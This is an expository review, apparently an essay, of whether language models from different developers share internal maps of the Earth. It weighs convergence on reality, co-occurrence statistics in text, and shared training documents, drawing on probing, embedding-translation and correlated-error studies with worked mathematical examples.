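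| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of several others? | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? | None, because training failed |

Position can be decodable from two models that do not share a geometry. The successful models were all accurate, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates from each with an $R^2$ close to 1, but their geometries differed greatly. CKA between models trained on different tasks fell as low as 0.48, even excluding the crossing task. Geometry also varied considerably between models trained on the same task from different random starting points.

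Park then trained models on two tasks at once. Every pair of these models had a CKA above 0.84. The most important comparison is between models with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and area and another on compass and inside. Their average CKA was about 0.85 in the later layers, and adding a third task did not raise it much. Models could not learn crossing when it was their only task, but they could learn it alongside any other task. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the principal components showed a recognisable map of the world without any probe.

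The "inside" task shows why extra tasks might help. If we stretch the map to twice its width, every city that was within an outline is still within it, so all the answers stay correct and the task can't teach a model the true proportions. Adding a question about distances rules out the stretched map, because stretching changes the distances between cities.

The distance task produced the most unusual geometry, even though the multitask argument might lead us to expect the most standard one. The distances between all the cities fix the flat map except for shifts, rotations and reflections. The number of maps that fit the answers evidently doesn't by itself determine the shape of a network's internal map. Something about how networks learn also matters, and Park leaves open what it is.

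Park credits the variety of tasks for the convergence, since the single-task models were already accurate and all the runs processed the same number of lines, 42 million. But each task came with a million distinct lines, so a model trained on two tasks also saw twice as many different examples, and the runs don't fully separate the two effects.

In a second experiment, Park added 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, to the Atlantic and trained the seven-task model further on questions about them. When the questions were about angles and compass directions, the model placed the new cities sensibly on its existing map. When they included distances, the model stored the new cities elsewhere, and a probe fitted to the old cities misplaced them by nearly ten times as much. This did not happen in a model trained with Atlantis from the start. Even a model with a good map may therefore fail to add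 new facts to it, which matters for chat models that have had a lot of later training.

Park acknowledges that a full test of the Platonic hypothesis would have to compare different architectures. All the models here used the same tiny six-layer version of Qwen2 and one kind of data. Their world was a flat rectangle, so Fiji and Samoa, which are close together on the globe, were at opposite ends. Every training line was calculated exactly from coordinates, unlike the text in travel writing or football reports. The experiment therefore supports one proposed cause of convergence under conditions that favour it, but it does not show that Qwen and Mistral share a map.

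### Translating between models without a dictionary

Work on embedding models does compare different architectures. These models turn a passage of text into one list of numbers, mainly for search engines. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate one model's lists into another's without any examples of the same text in both. Each list can be treated as a point in space. If the points from two models form the same distinctive shape, it should be possible to fit one set onto the other without labels, much as one can line up two photographs of the night sky without knowing any star's name.

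Their method, vec2vec, consists of several small networks. An adapter $A_1$ takes a list from model 1 into a common space, a shared network $T$ processes it, and another adapter $B_2$ takes it out into the space of model 2. The translation from 1 to 2 is therefore $F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1$, read from right to left, and $F_2 = B_1 \circ T \circ A_2$ goes the other way. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{gen}}\left(\lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{CC}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}} + \lambda_{\text{VSP}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{VSP}}\right),$$

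where each $\lambda$ is a weight. The adversarial term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ comes from additional networks that try to tell translated lists from genuine ones, while the translator learns to fool them. That alone would allow a translator to produce perfectly convincing lists for the wrong texts, so the other terms restrict it:

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ penalises changes to a list that goes into the common space and back out to its own model.
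- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}}$ penalises changes to a list that goes to the other model and back, so that $F_2(F_1(x))$ stays close to $x$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VSP}}$ penalises changes in how similar any two texts are to each other.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on two non-overlapping sets of a million passages from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They then checked whether each translation was closer to the correct text than to any other text in a batch of 8,192. It was 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the models. Some of these successes are weak evidence, because three of the five main models were built on the same base model, BERT, and their lists matched almost perfectly without translation. But between models with different bases, untranslated lists matched about 0 per cent of the time, and vec2vec still scored between 82 and 100 per cent.

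The method clearly fails in some cases. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, succeeded between 0 and 72 per cent of the time. On medical records, the scores between models with different bases ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Training was also unreliable. For one pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 random starting points gave a good translation, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. The unreliable training seems the least damaging of these problems to the hypothesis, because a translator could hardly match thousands of texts correctly by luck. Even a few good runs therefore show that a translation exists, although it may be hard to find.

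Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns two models' clouds more simply and reliably than vec2vec, using almost only rotations. The program divides each model's cloud into 20 clusters and pairs up the clusters by comparing how similar they are to one another. It repeats this 30 times and uses the paired clusters as landmarks, describing each text by its similarity to every landmark. Texts with similar descriptions in the two models become provisional pairs, from which the program calculates the best rotation and then improves it in steps. Accuracy was between 96 and 100 per cent for every pair of models, using 60,000 sentences and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec had needed days on a graphics card. Failures were rare, and accuracy in those cases was still around 90 per cent.

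The success of a near-rotation supports the convergence view, because a rotation cannot change the shape of a cloud. But the clouds are still far from identical. Once Dar had removed the part common to all texts, the average cosine similarity between a translated text and its target after the final step was only 0.49 to 0.71. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Unrelated lists are usually almost at right angles, so this is close enough to pick the right text out of thousands, but two copies of one map should match much more closely.

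None of this is specifically about geography. The translators may rely mostly on how broad topics, such as sport and medicine, are arranged relative to each other, so they may work less well on a list of cities, which all belong to one topic. The medical records may be a closer comparison because they are also texts of a single kind, but they differed from the training text in other ways too. Running the same methods on place names alone would be easy.

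### Why the middle layers might agree

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to derive the similarity from the structure of language. They start from the fact that a sentence and its translation have similar activations in a model's middle layers, but less similar ones near the input and output. To explain this, they propose that data has a hidden hierarchy, with meaning at the top and wording at the bottom, and that different languages share only the upper levels.

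The test used artificial languages. A computer starts with one symbol and replaces it with two others according to a rule, then replaces each of those with two more, and after four rounds it has a sentence of sixteen words. Two languages use the same rules for the early rounds but different rules and symbols for the later ones, so a sentence and its translation share the upper part of the tree these replacements form, but have no words in common.

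The best way to predict the next word in such a language is known exactly. It is to work up from the words to the hidden symbols above them, then back down to the next word. If a network carries out one step per layer, its middle layers will hold the most abstract symbols, which are the ones the languages share. Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers trained on these sentences, even when they trained a separate model on each language, a case that resembles two companies' models.

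The similarity also depended on how much the models had learned. With little data, they learned only the lower-level rules, which the languages do not share, so the models had little in common. They became similar once they began to learn the shared, higher-level rules, and the similarity then grew. So here too, weaker models should be less alike.

Doshi and colleagues distinguish similar neighbourhoods from shared coordinates. Two languages have similar neighbourhoods when the same items are close together in both. They have shared coordinates when the same direction has the same meaning in both, so that a probe fitted to one language works on the other. In the experiments, the common hierarchy was enough to produce similar neighbourhoods, but shared coordinates also required sentences that mixed the two languages. Making such sentences half as common about doubled the training data a model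 needed to develop shared coordinates, and with none, extra data didn't help.

Nothing aligns the axes of separately trained models, so the theory predicts that a latitude probe fitted to Llama should fail on Mistral until someone finds the transformation between their representations. A shared representation only requires the maps to match after a rotation, so such a failure would not be evidence against one.

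Two models can have similar neighbourhoods without sharing a map of the Earth, as the example of the six cities showed. The symbols in this theory have places in a tree but no positions in space, so two models could both store cities under provinces, provinces under countries and countries under continents, and still arrange the continents differently. Doshi and colleagues chose neighbour-based scores partly because global ones such as CKA have given the Platonic hypothesis less support. Their tests on full-sized language models compare two languages inside one model, so their evidence about separate models comes only from the artificial languages.

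### What the view predicts for maps of the Earth

If different model families have converged on one representation of the globe, a rotation fitted on some cities should carry the remaining cities from one model's internal map to their correct places on another's. This should work for cities on different continents as well as for neighbours. The match should be best in the middle layers and improve as models become more capable. Because all the models describe the same world, a model trained only on Chinese text should also match one trained only on Spanish, and a non-transformer model should match a transformer.

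It would count heavily against the view if two capable models both answered geographical questions accurately using internal maps that no rotation could align. Park's single-task models did this on a small scale, so it could happen, although a defender would reply that real models have many more tasks. Finding the closest matches among weak models would also count against the view, as would matches that disappeared when the models' training documents no longer overlapped.

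Convergence on reality explains why models agree where they are right. It gives no obvious reason for them to share errors, such as attaching Madagascar to Africa or getting mountain temperatures wrong in the same way, because those errors do not reflect the Earth. A defender of the view can reply that every model was trained on the same incomplete account of the world, but then the resemblance comes from that account rather than from the world.

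## The view that the statistics of text produce the map

The text-statistics view attributes the map to how people write about places. Writers tend to mention a place together with places near it, and they describe neighbouring places in similar words. A program that fits these patterns can form a rough map without any concept of a planet.

### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to recover a map from the statistics of text before large language models existed. They took three to five million words from each of the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times, and looked at how the papers used the names of 50 large American cities. Most pairs of cities rarely appear in the same paragraph, so counting shared paragraphs would have produced little data. They instead used latent semantic analysis, which counts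 how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses each word's counts to 300 numbers. Two cities can get similar numbers because they appear with similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. A second program then placed the cities on a plane, with cities that had similar numbers close together.

One axis of the sheet correlated with longitude (0.61 for the Wall Street Journal, about 0.3 for the other two newspapers) and the other with latitude (0.32 to 0.44). These maps are poor compared with those of students in Memphis, who scored above 0.8 on both axes when they marked the same cities on a blank sheet. But the newspapers weren't written to teach geography, and the result fits the slogan that "cities that are located together are debated together".

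American news stories often open with a city and its state, so shared state names might entirely explain why the newspaper maps resemble the real one. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis on a trillion words of general text, counting only how often two city names appeared within four or five words of each other. The resulting map correlated with the real one at 0.32, within the range of the newspaper maps (0.28 to 0.53), but required about 250,000 times as much text. Most of the geographic information in text therefore seems to be indirect. Some of the similarity also had nothing to do with geography. For example, "New York" came out close to "New Orleans", but also fairly close to "a new house" and "a new book".

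A map built from similarities alone cannot distinguish north from south. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, got around this by using the words for the compass points. They scored each of 25 European capitals by how much closer its word vector was to "north" than to "south", did the same for east and west, and repeated this in eight languages. They found that word statistics contain some information about direction, but only a little. Real latitude explained 24 per cent of the variation in the north–south score, and real longitude explained only 10 per cent of the variation in the east–west score.

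### Language models against word vectors

Early language models did not encode the locations of cities much better than static word embeddings did, as expected if co-occurrence explains the maps. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) fitted probes for latitude and longitude to five language models and to Word2Vec, a standard set of static embeddings. They used 3,527 cities and scored each probe by how much smaller its average error was than that of a probe fitted to shuffled coordinates.

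| Model | Error removed, linear probe | Error removed, small neural network as probe |
|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 56% | 59% |
| Word2Vec | 50% | 67% |
| RoBERTa large | 47% | 52% |
| BERT base | 45% | 48% |
| RoBERTa base | 40% | 47% |
| GPT-2 | 36% | 42% |

The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, small enough to find the right continent but not much more. Liétard and colleagues suggest that text might supply even this much information by linking places. For example, people often write about the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö, though the cities are in different countries. Other cities are linked because they share a municipality or suffered the same flood. A model that condenses thousands of such links could end up with a map.

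The comparison favors Word2Vec, because its training data was about 100 billion words of news and BERT's was about 3.3 billion words. On the places that Gurnee and Tegmark used, Barenholtz got an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 from static embeddings, well below the later Llama-2's score. Static embeddings give only a lower bound on what word statistics can do, so the difference doesn't show that Llama-2 used anything beyond word statistics.

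### From counts to waves

For word embeddings, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives why counting words should produce a map that a *linear* probe can read.

They start with a table of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other. If the words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix is

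$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

A pair of words gets 0 if the words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 if they appear together three times as often, and −2 if they never appear together. The division stops cities from dominating the table just because they are famous.

Training a program such as Word2Vec comes close to solving a simple problem: find a short vector for each word so that the product of any two words' vectors matches their entry in $M$. The solution uses the eigenvectors of $M$. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word that keeps its shape when we multiply it by the matrix and changes only in size, by a factor called the eigenvalue. If $\phi_{i\mu}$ is word $i$'s number in the $\mu$-th eigenvector and $\lambda_\mu$ the eigenvalue, then word $i$'s vector has the components

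$$w_{i\mu} = \phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}.$$

Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues count for most, and a program that can store only 300 numbers per word keeps the top 300.

Now comes the geographical assumption. For places at positions $x_i$ and $x_j$,

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\tilde{C}(\text{distance between } x_i \text{ and } x_j).$$

Because no part of the map is special, London and Paris should appear together in text as often as any other two cities about 340 km apart, once we adjust for how famous each city is. $M_{ij}$ therefore also depends only on the distance between the two cities, through some function $C$ that is large for neighbours and decreases with distance.

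To see what the eigenvectors look like, imagine towns evenly spaced around a ring, each with a number. Multiplying by $M$ replaces every town's number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, in which nearby towns count most. Suppose the numbers rise and fall once around the ring. Each town's neighbours have nearly the same number as the town itself, so the sum is large. If the numbers instead flip sign from one town to the next, the neighbours largely cancel. In both cases the pattern keeps its shape, because every town has the same surroundings. The eigenvectors are therefore waves, and the slowest have the largest eigenvalues. For a $C$ that fades exponentially over a distance $\sigma$, the eigenvalue of a wave with $k$ radians per unit of distance is, when the towns are dense,

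$$\lambda = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2},$$

which falls as the wave gets faster. Karkada and colleagues show that a line with two ends follows the same formula with slightly different wavelengths. Real places are unevenly spaced, so nobody can solve that case on paper, but a computer still finds slow variation in the leading components.

The derivation also assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but for Wikipedia text it has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The proof still works under a weaker form of the assumption, though its predictions then get the relative sizes of the components right and usually get their absolute sizes wrong.

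### Four towns on a road

A small case shows both what the method recovers and what it distorts. Put four towns on a straight road at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let the similarity between two towns be $2^{-\text{distance}}$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.125\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0.125 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Centring removes whatever all the towns have in common. We subtract each row's average and each column's average, then add back the overall average. The first row becomes 0.578, −0.016, −0.266, −0.297.

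The leading eigenvector of the centred table is (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1). Multiplying the first row by it gives 0.578 − 0.008 + 0.133 + 0.297 = 1, which is the first town's entry in the eigenvector. Each of the other rows also gives its town's entry, so the eigenvalue is 1. The remaining two eigenvectors have eigenvalues of about 0.56 and 0.38.

The towns come out in the right order, though nobody supplied their positions. But the two middle towns are 1 apart, while each end town is only 0.5 from its neighbour. The ends are squeezed because the four numbers are the sines of 90, 30, −30 and −90 degrees. They follow half a sine wave, which flattens near its peak and trough.

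A linear probe given only this component puts the towns at 0.1, 0.8, 2.2 and 2.9, for an $R^2$ of 0.98. The second component, (1, −1, −1, 1), separates the end towns from the middle ones and doesn't improve the fit. The third, (0.5, −1, 1, −0.5), corrects the remaining error. This is unsurprising, since three components and a constant can fit any four positions, but the example shows the general pattern that slow waves give the rough position and faster ones sharpen it.

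However, the vectors lie along a curve, even though a town's position on the road is easy to decode from them. With all the components included, towns one step apart on the road are 1 apart in the vector space, towns two steps apart are 1.22 apart, and towns three steps apart are 1.32 apart. Once two places are far enough apart to have little in common, moving them further apart on the road barely changes the distance between their vectors. If language models inherit their geometry from co-occurrence, two models' maps could match each other closely even if neither shows the Earth's distances to scale.

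### How many components a probe needs

Karkada and colleagues also prove how fast a linear probe improves as it gets more components. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the squared error as a share of the total variation in position, which is $1-R^2$. For places on an evenly spaced grid that wraps around at its edges, the best probe on the first $r$ components in $D$ dimensions has an error that falls at least as fast as

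$$\varepsilon^2 \sim r^{-1/D}.$$

Halving the error bound takes twice as many components on a line and four times as many on a map, where $D$ is 2. The probe approximates a straight slope (latitude rising steadily from south to north) by adding waves together, and the remaining error is the part of the slope that only higher-frequency waves could supply. A map has many more waves of a given frequency than a line because they can run in any direction, so the same number of components captures less detail.

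This is a bound, and the four towns did far better with one component. The rate is slow because smooth waves fit badly at the wrap-around, where the coordinate jumps from its highest value to its lowest. Longitude makes such a jump in the Pacific. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 in a test for circular longitude and suggests that the model may represent longitude as a loop, as the theory would predict for places spread all the way around the globe. Karkada and colleagues checked their rate on the years from 1900 to 2020, which form a line, and found about the predicted decline, but they did not check it on places.

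### The 48 states

For geography, the researchers compared the leading components for the 48 contiguous American states from four sources: their theory, word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, a text-embedding model called EmbeddingGemma, and the activations of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. The theory assumed that similarity fades exponentially with distance, over about 20 degrees. They chose that figure by eye, and it makes little difference to the shapes. When they coloured the states by their value on each component, all four sets of maps showed similar gradual changes across the country.

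This comparison is good evidence that the theory applies beyond word embeddings, at least for one familiar country, but it has limits. It is visual, with no score for how well the patterns match. The prompt for both Gemma models was "The location of the US state" followed by the name, which encourages the models to represent geography. Both models also come from Google, so their agreement is weak evidence about models from different companies. For Gemma 2, the researchers also left out the strongest component because it picked out states with two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York, so the largest difference between states in that model was apparently in how their names are written.

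### A calendar with the months kept apart

An experiment on the calendar suggests that the map does not depend entirely on sentences that name two places together, such as "the train from Lyon to Marseille". In word embeddings, the twelve months form a circle, with December next to January. Karkada and colleagues took the Wikipedia table, which covers 25,000 words, and set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors were close to the original entries.

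The information survives because other words also have seasons. "Ski" appears near December more than near August, and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$ and occurs at time $t$ with probability

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr),$$

where $g$ is highest at zero. Averaging over the year gives every pair of words a co-occurrence that depends only on the gap between their favourite times, so in this model the distance rule follows from the hidden season and nobody has to assume it. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words. The deletion changed 144 entries out of 625 million, far too few to disturb waves that thousands of other words support. Compression is essential here, since vectors with 25,000 numbers could reproduce the deleted zeros along with everything else, while shorter ones have room only for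 the broad pattern.

Ten seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough, as they aren't tied to a season.

Karkada and colleagues say that a similar argument applies to geography, with many words tied to regions as "ski" is tied to winter. Examples would be "fjord", "monsoon" and "rouble". If so, a developer could delete every passage that mentions two places together and the model would still learn where they are. This claim is stronger than the one about neighbouring cities in the news, and so far it is only an analogy with the calendar. The calendar proof spreads seasonal words evenly over the year, but English words cover Britain much more densely than Kazakhstan. I expect the map would survive such a deletion in western Europe and degrade in regions that few words are tied to.

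### Does co-occurrence follow distance?

Karkada and colleagues measured the distance rule directly for months and years, and it holds well there. The best direct measurements for places come from older studies of cities in the news, and they support the rule less strongly.

Hu, Ye and Shaw (2018), in *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles*, counted Guardian articles that mentioned any two of 100 American cities. They fitted a "gravity" model,

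$$c_{ij} \propto \frac{c_i\,c_j}{d_{ij}^{\,\beta}},$$

in which $c_{ij}$ is the number of articles that mention both cities, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the numbers that mention each, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The exponent $\beta$ came to only 0.23, so doubling the distance between two cities cut their joint mentions by about 15 per cent. An earlier study of another source had found 0.2. The exponent also varied greatly by subject. For disasters it was 0.61, a cut of about a third per doubling, since a hurricane hits neighbouring cities together. For sport it was 0.08, and for celebrities, prizes and the like 0.03, which is practically no effect of distance.

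These figures probably understate the effect. Hu and colleagues had to leave out the 1,105 pairs that never appeared together, and they counted two cities as appearing together if they were anywhere in the same article, even thousands of words apart. Still, direct co-occurrence looks like a weak source of geography, which fits the 250,000-fold difference in text that Louwerse and Zwaan needed. The stronger signal is again indirect. *Onomastics 2.0* (2013) compared cities by how much they co-occur with the same other names. On Wikipedia this similarity tracked distance closely, at least after averaging over large groups of pairs, but on Twitter it did not track distance significantly. So only some kinds of text contain a map, and encyclopedias seem to be among the best.

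Cities are also mentioned together for reasons other than distance. In a thesis on 151 European cities, Nijman (2022) found that pairs within the English-speaking sphere tended to appear together in the English Wikipedia more often than a gravity model predicts, as did pairs within the French-speaking sphere in the French Wikipedia. A map learned from such text should place those cities closer together than they are. Similarly, the otherwise smooth curve of historical time in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles are about them.

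### Matching maps without matching documents

If the text-statistics view is right, it gives a reason to expect shared maps, although people often offer it as a debunking of them. The waves on a ring are the same for every $C$ that depends only on distance, and only their sizes vary. On the road with four towns, the leading component changes only slightly. A second body of text in which similarity fades twice as fast, as $4^{-\text{distance}}$, would give (1, 0.55, −0.55, −1) instead of (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1). Two companies could train models on collections with no documents in common and still get closely matching arrangements of places, provided that both collections link places by distance.

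Some evidence supports the first half of this. In *The Chinese Route Argument*, Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012) applied the newspaper method to Chinese books and located 48 Chinese cities with a correlation of 0.57. With Arabic books and news, they located 50 Middle Eastern cities with a correlation of 0.53, compared with about 0.13 for random pairings. So quite different texts in unrelated languages both contain maps. But the maps cover different regions, so they can't be compared directly. To test the theory, the study would have had to locate the same cities using separate collections of text, which it did not do.

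Louwerse and colleagues mention that the method had also worked on Middle-earth, which complicates the idea that models converge on reality. Tolkien kept to one geography, and this was enough for the method to work even though no real climate or trade shaped what people wrote about the continent.

The two views are harder to separate for the real Earth. The idealised proof by Huh and colleagues also relies on co-occurrence, and a supporter of convergence can accept the whole derivation above and add that places co-occur by distance because that is how the world is. The views make different predictions only where the text is a distorted record of the world. If models converge on the Earth, better models should correct the pull between cities that share a language. If they converge on the statistics of text, that pull should remain, and should differ between a model trained on French and one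 trained on English.

The text-statistics view can also explain errors that models share, which the convergence view did not explain well. Karkada and colleagues computed the embeddings for towns on a square grid, with similarity falling exponentially with distance. The embeddings reproduced the centre of the grid accurately but distorted the edges, like the squeezed ends of the road. Any model that relied on a few leading components would therefore misplace Patagonia, New Zealand and other places at the edge of the inhabited world in similar ways. Models trained on different English texts would also share the biases of English.

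### What word vectors leave out

In a static embedding, "Georgia" the American state and Georgia the country in the Caucasus must share one vector, which will lie somewhere between Atlanta and Tbilisi and be wrong for both places. Transformers can use the rest of the sentence to tell the two meanings apart. Karkada and colleagues show this with "May", which is also a common verb and therefore lies off the circle of months. When the prompt is just "May", it stays off the circle through all of the model's layers. When "May" follows "The month of the year is", it moves into place over successive layers, though their theory doesn't describe how.

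Counts of pairs also ignore word order. "Oslo is north of Rome" and "Rome is north of Oslo" contain the same words at nearly the same distances, so they add almost the same counts to the table. A transformer can learn the difference, so it can also learn the explicit statements in an atlas. Researchers still dispute how much of a large model's geography comes from such statements and how much from co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues cite work showing that language models learn simple pair statistics before more complicated patterns, and they suggest that the rest is built on top of those statistics. On that account, co-occurrence alone would produce a crude map of place names, and a good map would require something else as well.

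The land-or-water maps are harder to explain, because the question contains no place names. If a program adds up the vectors of the words in the prompt, as people usually do with static embeddings, its score for "Land" is one number for the latitude plus one for the longitude. Two points on land, 50° N 10° E in Germany and 10° S 40° W in Brazil, use the same latitudes and longitudes as two points in the Atlantic, 50° N 40° W and 10° S 10° E. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so the program cannot score both land points above both sea points. A sum like this could produce the map from the smallest Qwen model that drew any water, which has land in the north-east and little in the south-west, but not a map that gets all four points right. To do that, a model has to combine latitude and longitude in some way other than adding their scores, and the theory of word embeddings has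 no step that does this.

A model may be able to learn an internal map even if nearby cities don't appear together more often in its training text. Park's small transformers learned one from lines of calculated answers, such as the distance between two numbered cities. Unless the program that generated those lines favoured nearby pairs, nearby cities appeared together no more often than distant ones. The geographic information was in the relation between two city names and the answer, and a table of how often pairs appear together cannot record a three-way relation.

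## The view that models learned from the same documents

The shared-documents view is that models have similar maps because they learned from the same particular pages. Anyone can download Wikipedia articles that give a town's latitude and longitude, or GeoNames, a public database with the positions of 25 million named places. If Alibaba, Google and Mistral all trained models on copies of these, the models could produce similar maps because they learned the same coordinates. Training one model on another model's answers could also make their maps similar.

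Unlike the text-statistics view, this view attributes the similarity between maps to particular sources, so models that share fewer training documents should have less similar maps.

This view explains answers to land-or-water questions better than the theory of word vectors does, because those questions contain no place names. A table of coordinates lists each place beside its latitude and longitude. A model that even vaguely remembered thousands of these lines could tell roughly where the land is. It would have to infer where the sea is, because a list of towns doesn't include points in the water.

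### What developers disclose

Few developers publish a full list of their training data, but many name their main sources. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) found from developers' papers that GPT-3, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. GPT-3, Llama and PaLM also learned from Wikipedia and collections of books. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages, and wikipedia.org is among its most frequent sites, so developers who don't download Wikipedia separately may still get much of it.

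*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, and acknowledges that all four have overlapping training data and that complete independence is unattainable at this scale. For Mistral, the overlap is a reasonable assumption rather than a measurement. Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* that the company has not disclosed even the mix of languages in its data.

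The size of the overlap is easier to measure for open datasets. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found the largest overlaps among datasets that different teams had filtered from Common Crawl. Two of these, C4 and CulturaX, share 9.16 billion tokens of Arabic, while CulturaX and another Arabic collection share only 0.41 billion. The percentage depends on which dataset it is calculated from. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of the Tamil portion of C4 also appears in CulturaX, but only 7 per cent of the Tamil portion of CulturaX appears in C4. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes an openly licensed collection that has less than 2 per cent of pages in common with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, another dataset filtered from Common Crawl.

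These percentages may not matter much for geography. The list that Decoupes and colleagues took from GeoNames has 4,916 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. At 20 tokens a line, a table of their coordinates would take up about 100,000 tokens, or one part in two million of a collection of 200 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. Two collections could therefore share every coordinate table while overlapping by only 1 per cent, or share none while overlapping by half. Testing this view requires the overlap for pages with coordinates, which nobody seems to have published.

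### Text that other models wrote

Developers also train models on synthetic text, which a program or another model generates. The data for Agaram 2.5B, a Tamil model, includes synthetic questions and answers as well as questions based on Wikipedia. A company could similarly turn a gazetteer into millions of geographical exercises. henry guessed that GPT-4.1 was trained on such exercises, but this is unconfirmed. henry also doubted that training on images explained the model's sharp coastlines, because the text-only Llama 405B had drawn equally sharp ones. The same comparison slightly weakens the guess about exercises, since it suggests that sharp coastlines don't require them either, unless Meta used them too.

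In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's answers, often including the probabilities. If the larger model gives "Land" a probability of 0.7 for a point in the Mozambique Channel, the smaller one learns to do the same, even though no document puts land there. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Comparing their land-or-water maps would show how much resemblance a known common source produces, giving a baseline for pairs like Qwen and Mistral.

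Models can also pass on mistakes by grading each other's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. If a developer uses such a judge to filter synthetic training data, it is most likely to let through the errors it makes itself.

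### Why shared mistakes are better evidence

Two models may both put land at 50° N 10° E because Germany is there, but real geography can't explain why both would put land at the same empty spot in the ocean. Publishers of street maps have long used the same principle, adding small invented streets to expose anyone who copies their maps.

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they learned from unrelated sources and make their errors at random, both will be right on 64 per cent of the questions, and they will choose the same wrong option on about 1.3 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓). If one is a copy of the other, both will be right on 80 per cent and choose the same wrong option on 20 per cent. Copying therefore makes a shared correct answer only 1.25 times as likely, but a shared wrong answer 15 times as likely. For land-or-water questions, which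 have only one wrong answer, copying makes a shared wrong answer 5 times as likely.

But real errors are not random, as the temperatures in the mountains showed. A shared error is strong evidence of a common source only if the question itself would not lead two independent models to make it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to this agreement when the others stay the same.

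| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Actual agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Added by a common developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a common architecture | 7.6 points | not estimated |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

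Having the same developer makes a difference, as the shared-documents view predicts, but not a large one. On Helm, accuracy matters far more. This could be because more capable models learn more of what the same pages say, including the misconceptions, or because they converge in the way Huh and colleagues propose. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain this, since the best models would agree on the true answer to those questions and both be marked wrong.

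One pair of models on Helm is hard to explain without a common source. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and chose the same wrong option on all but about four of them (99.87 per cent agreement). By comparison, two Llama models, one of which Meta built on a text model closely related to the other, agreed on 97 per cent of their joint errors. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the Google and Writer models, so the name of the company that sells a model evidently does not always make its origin clear.

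Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

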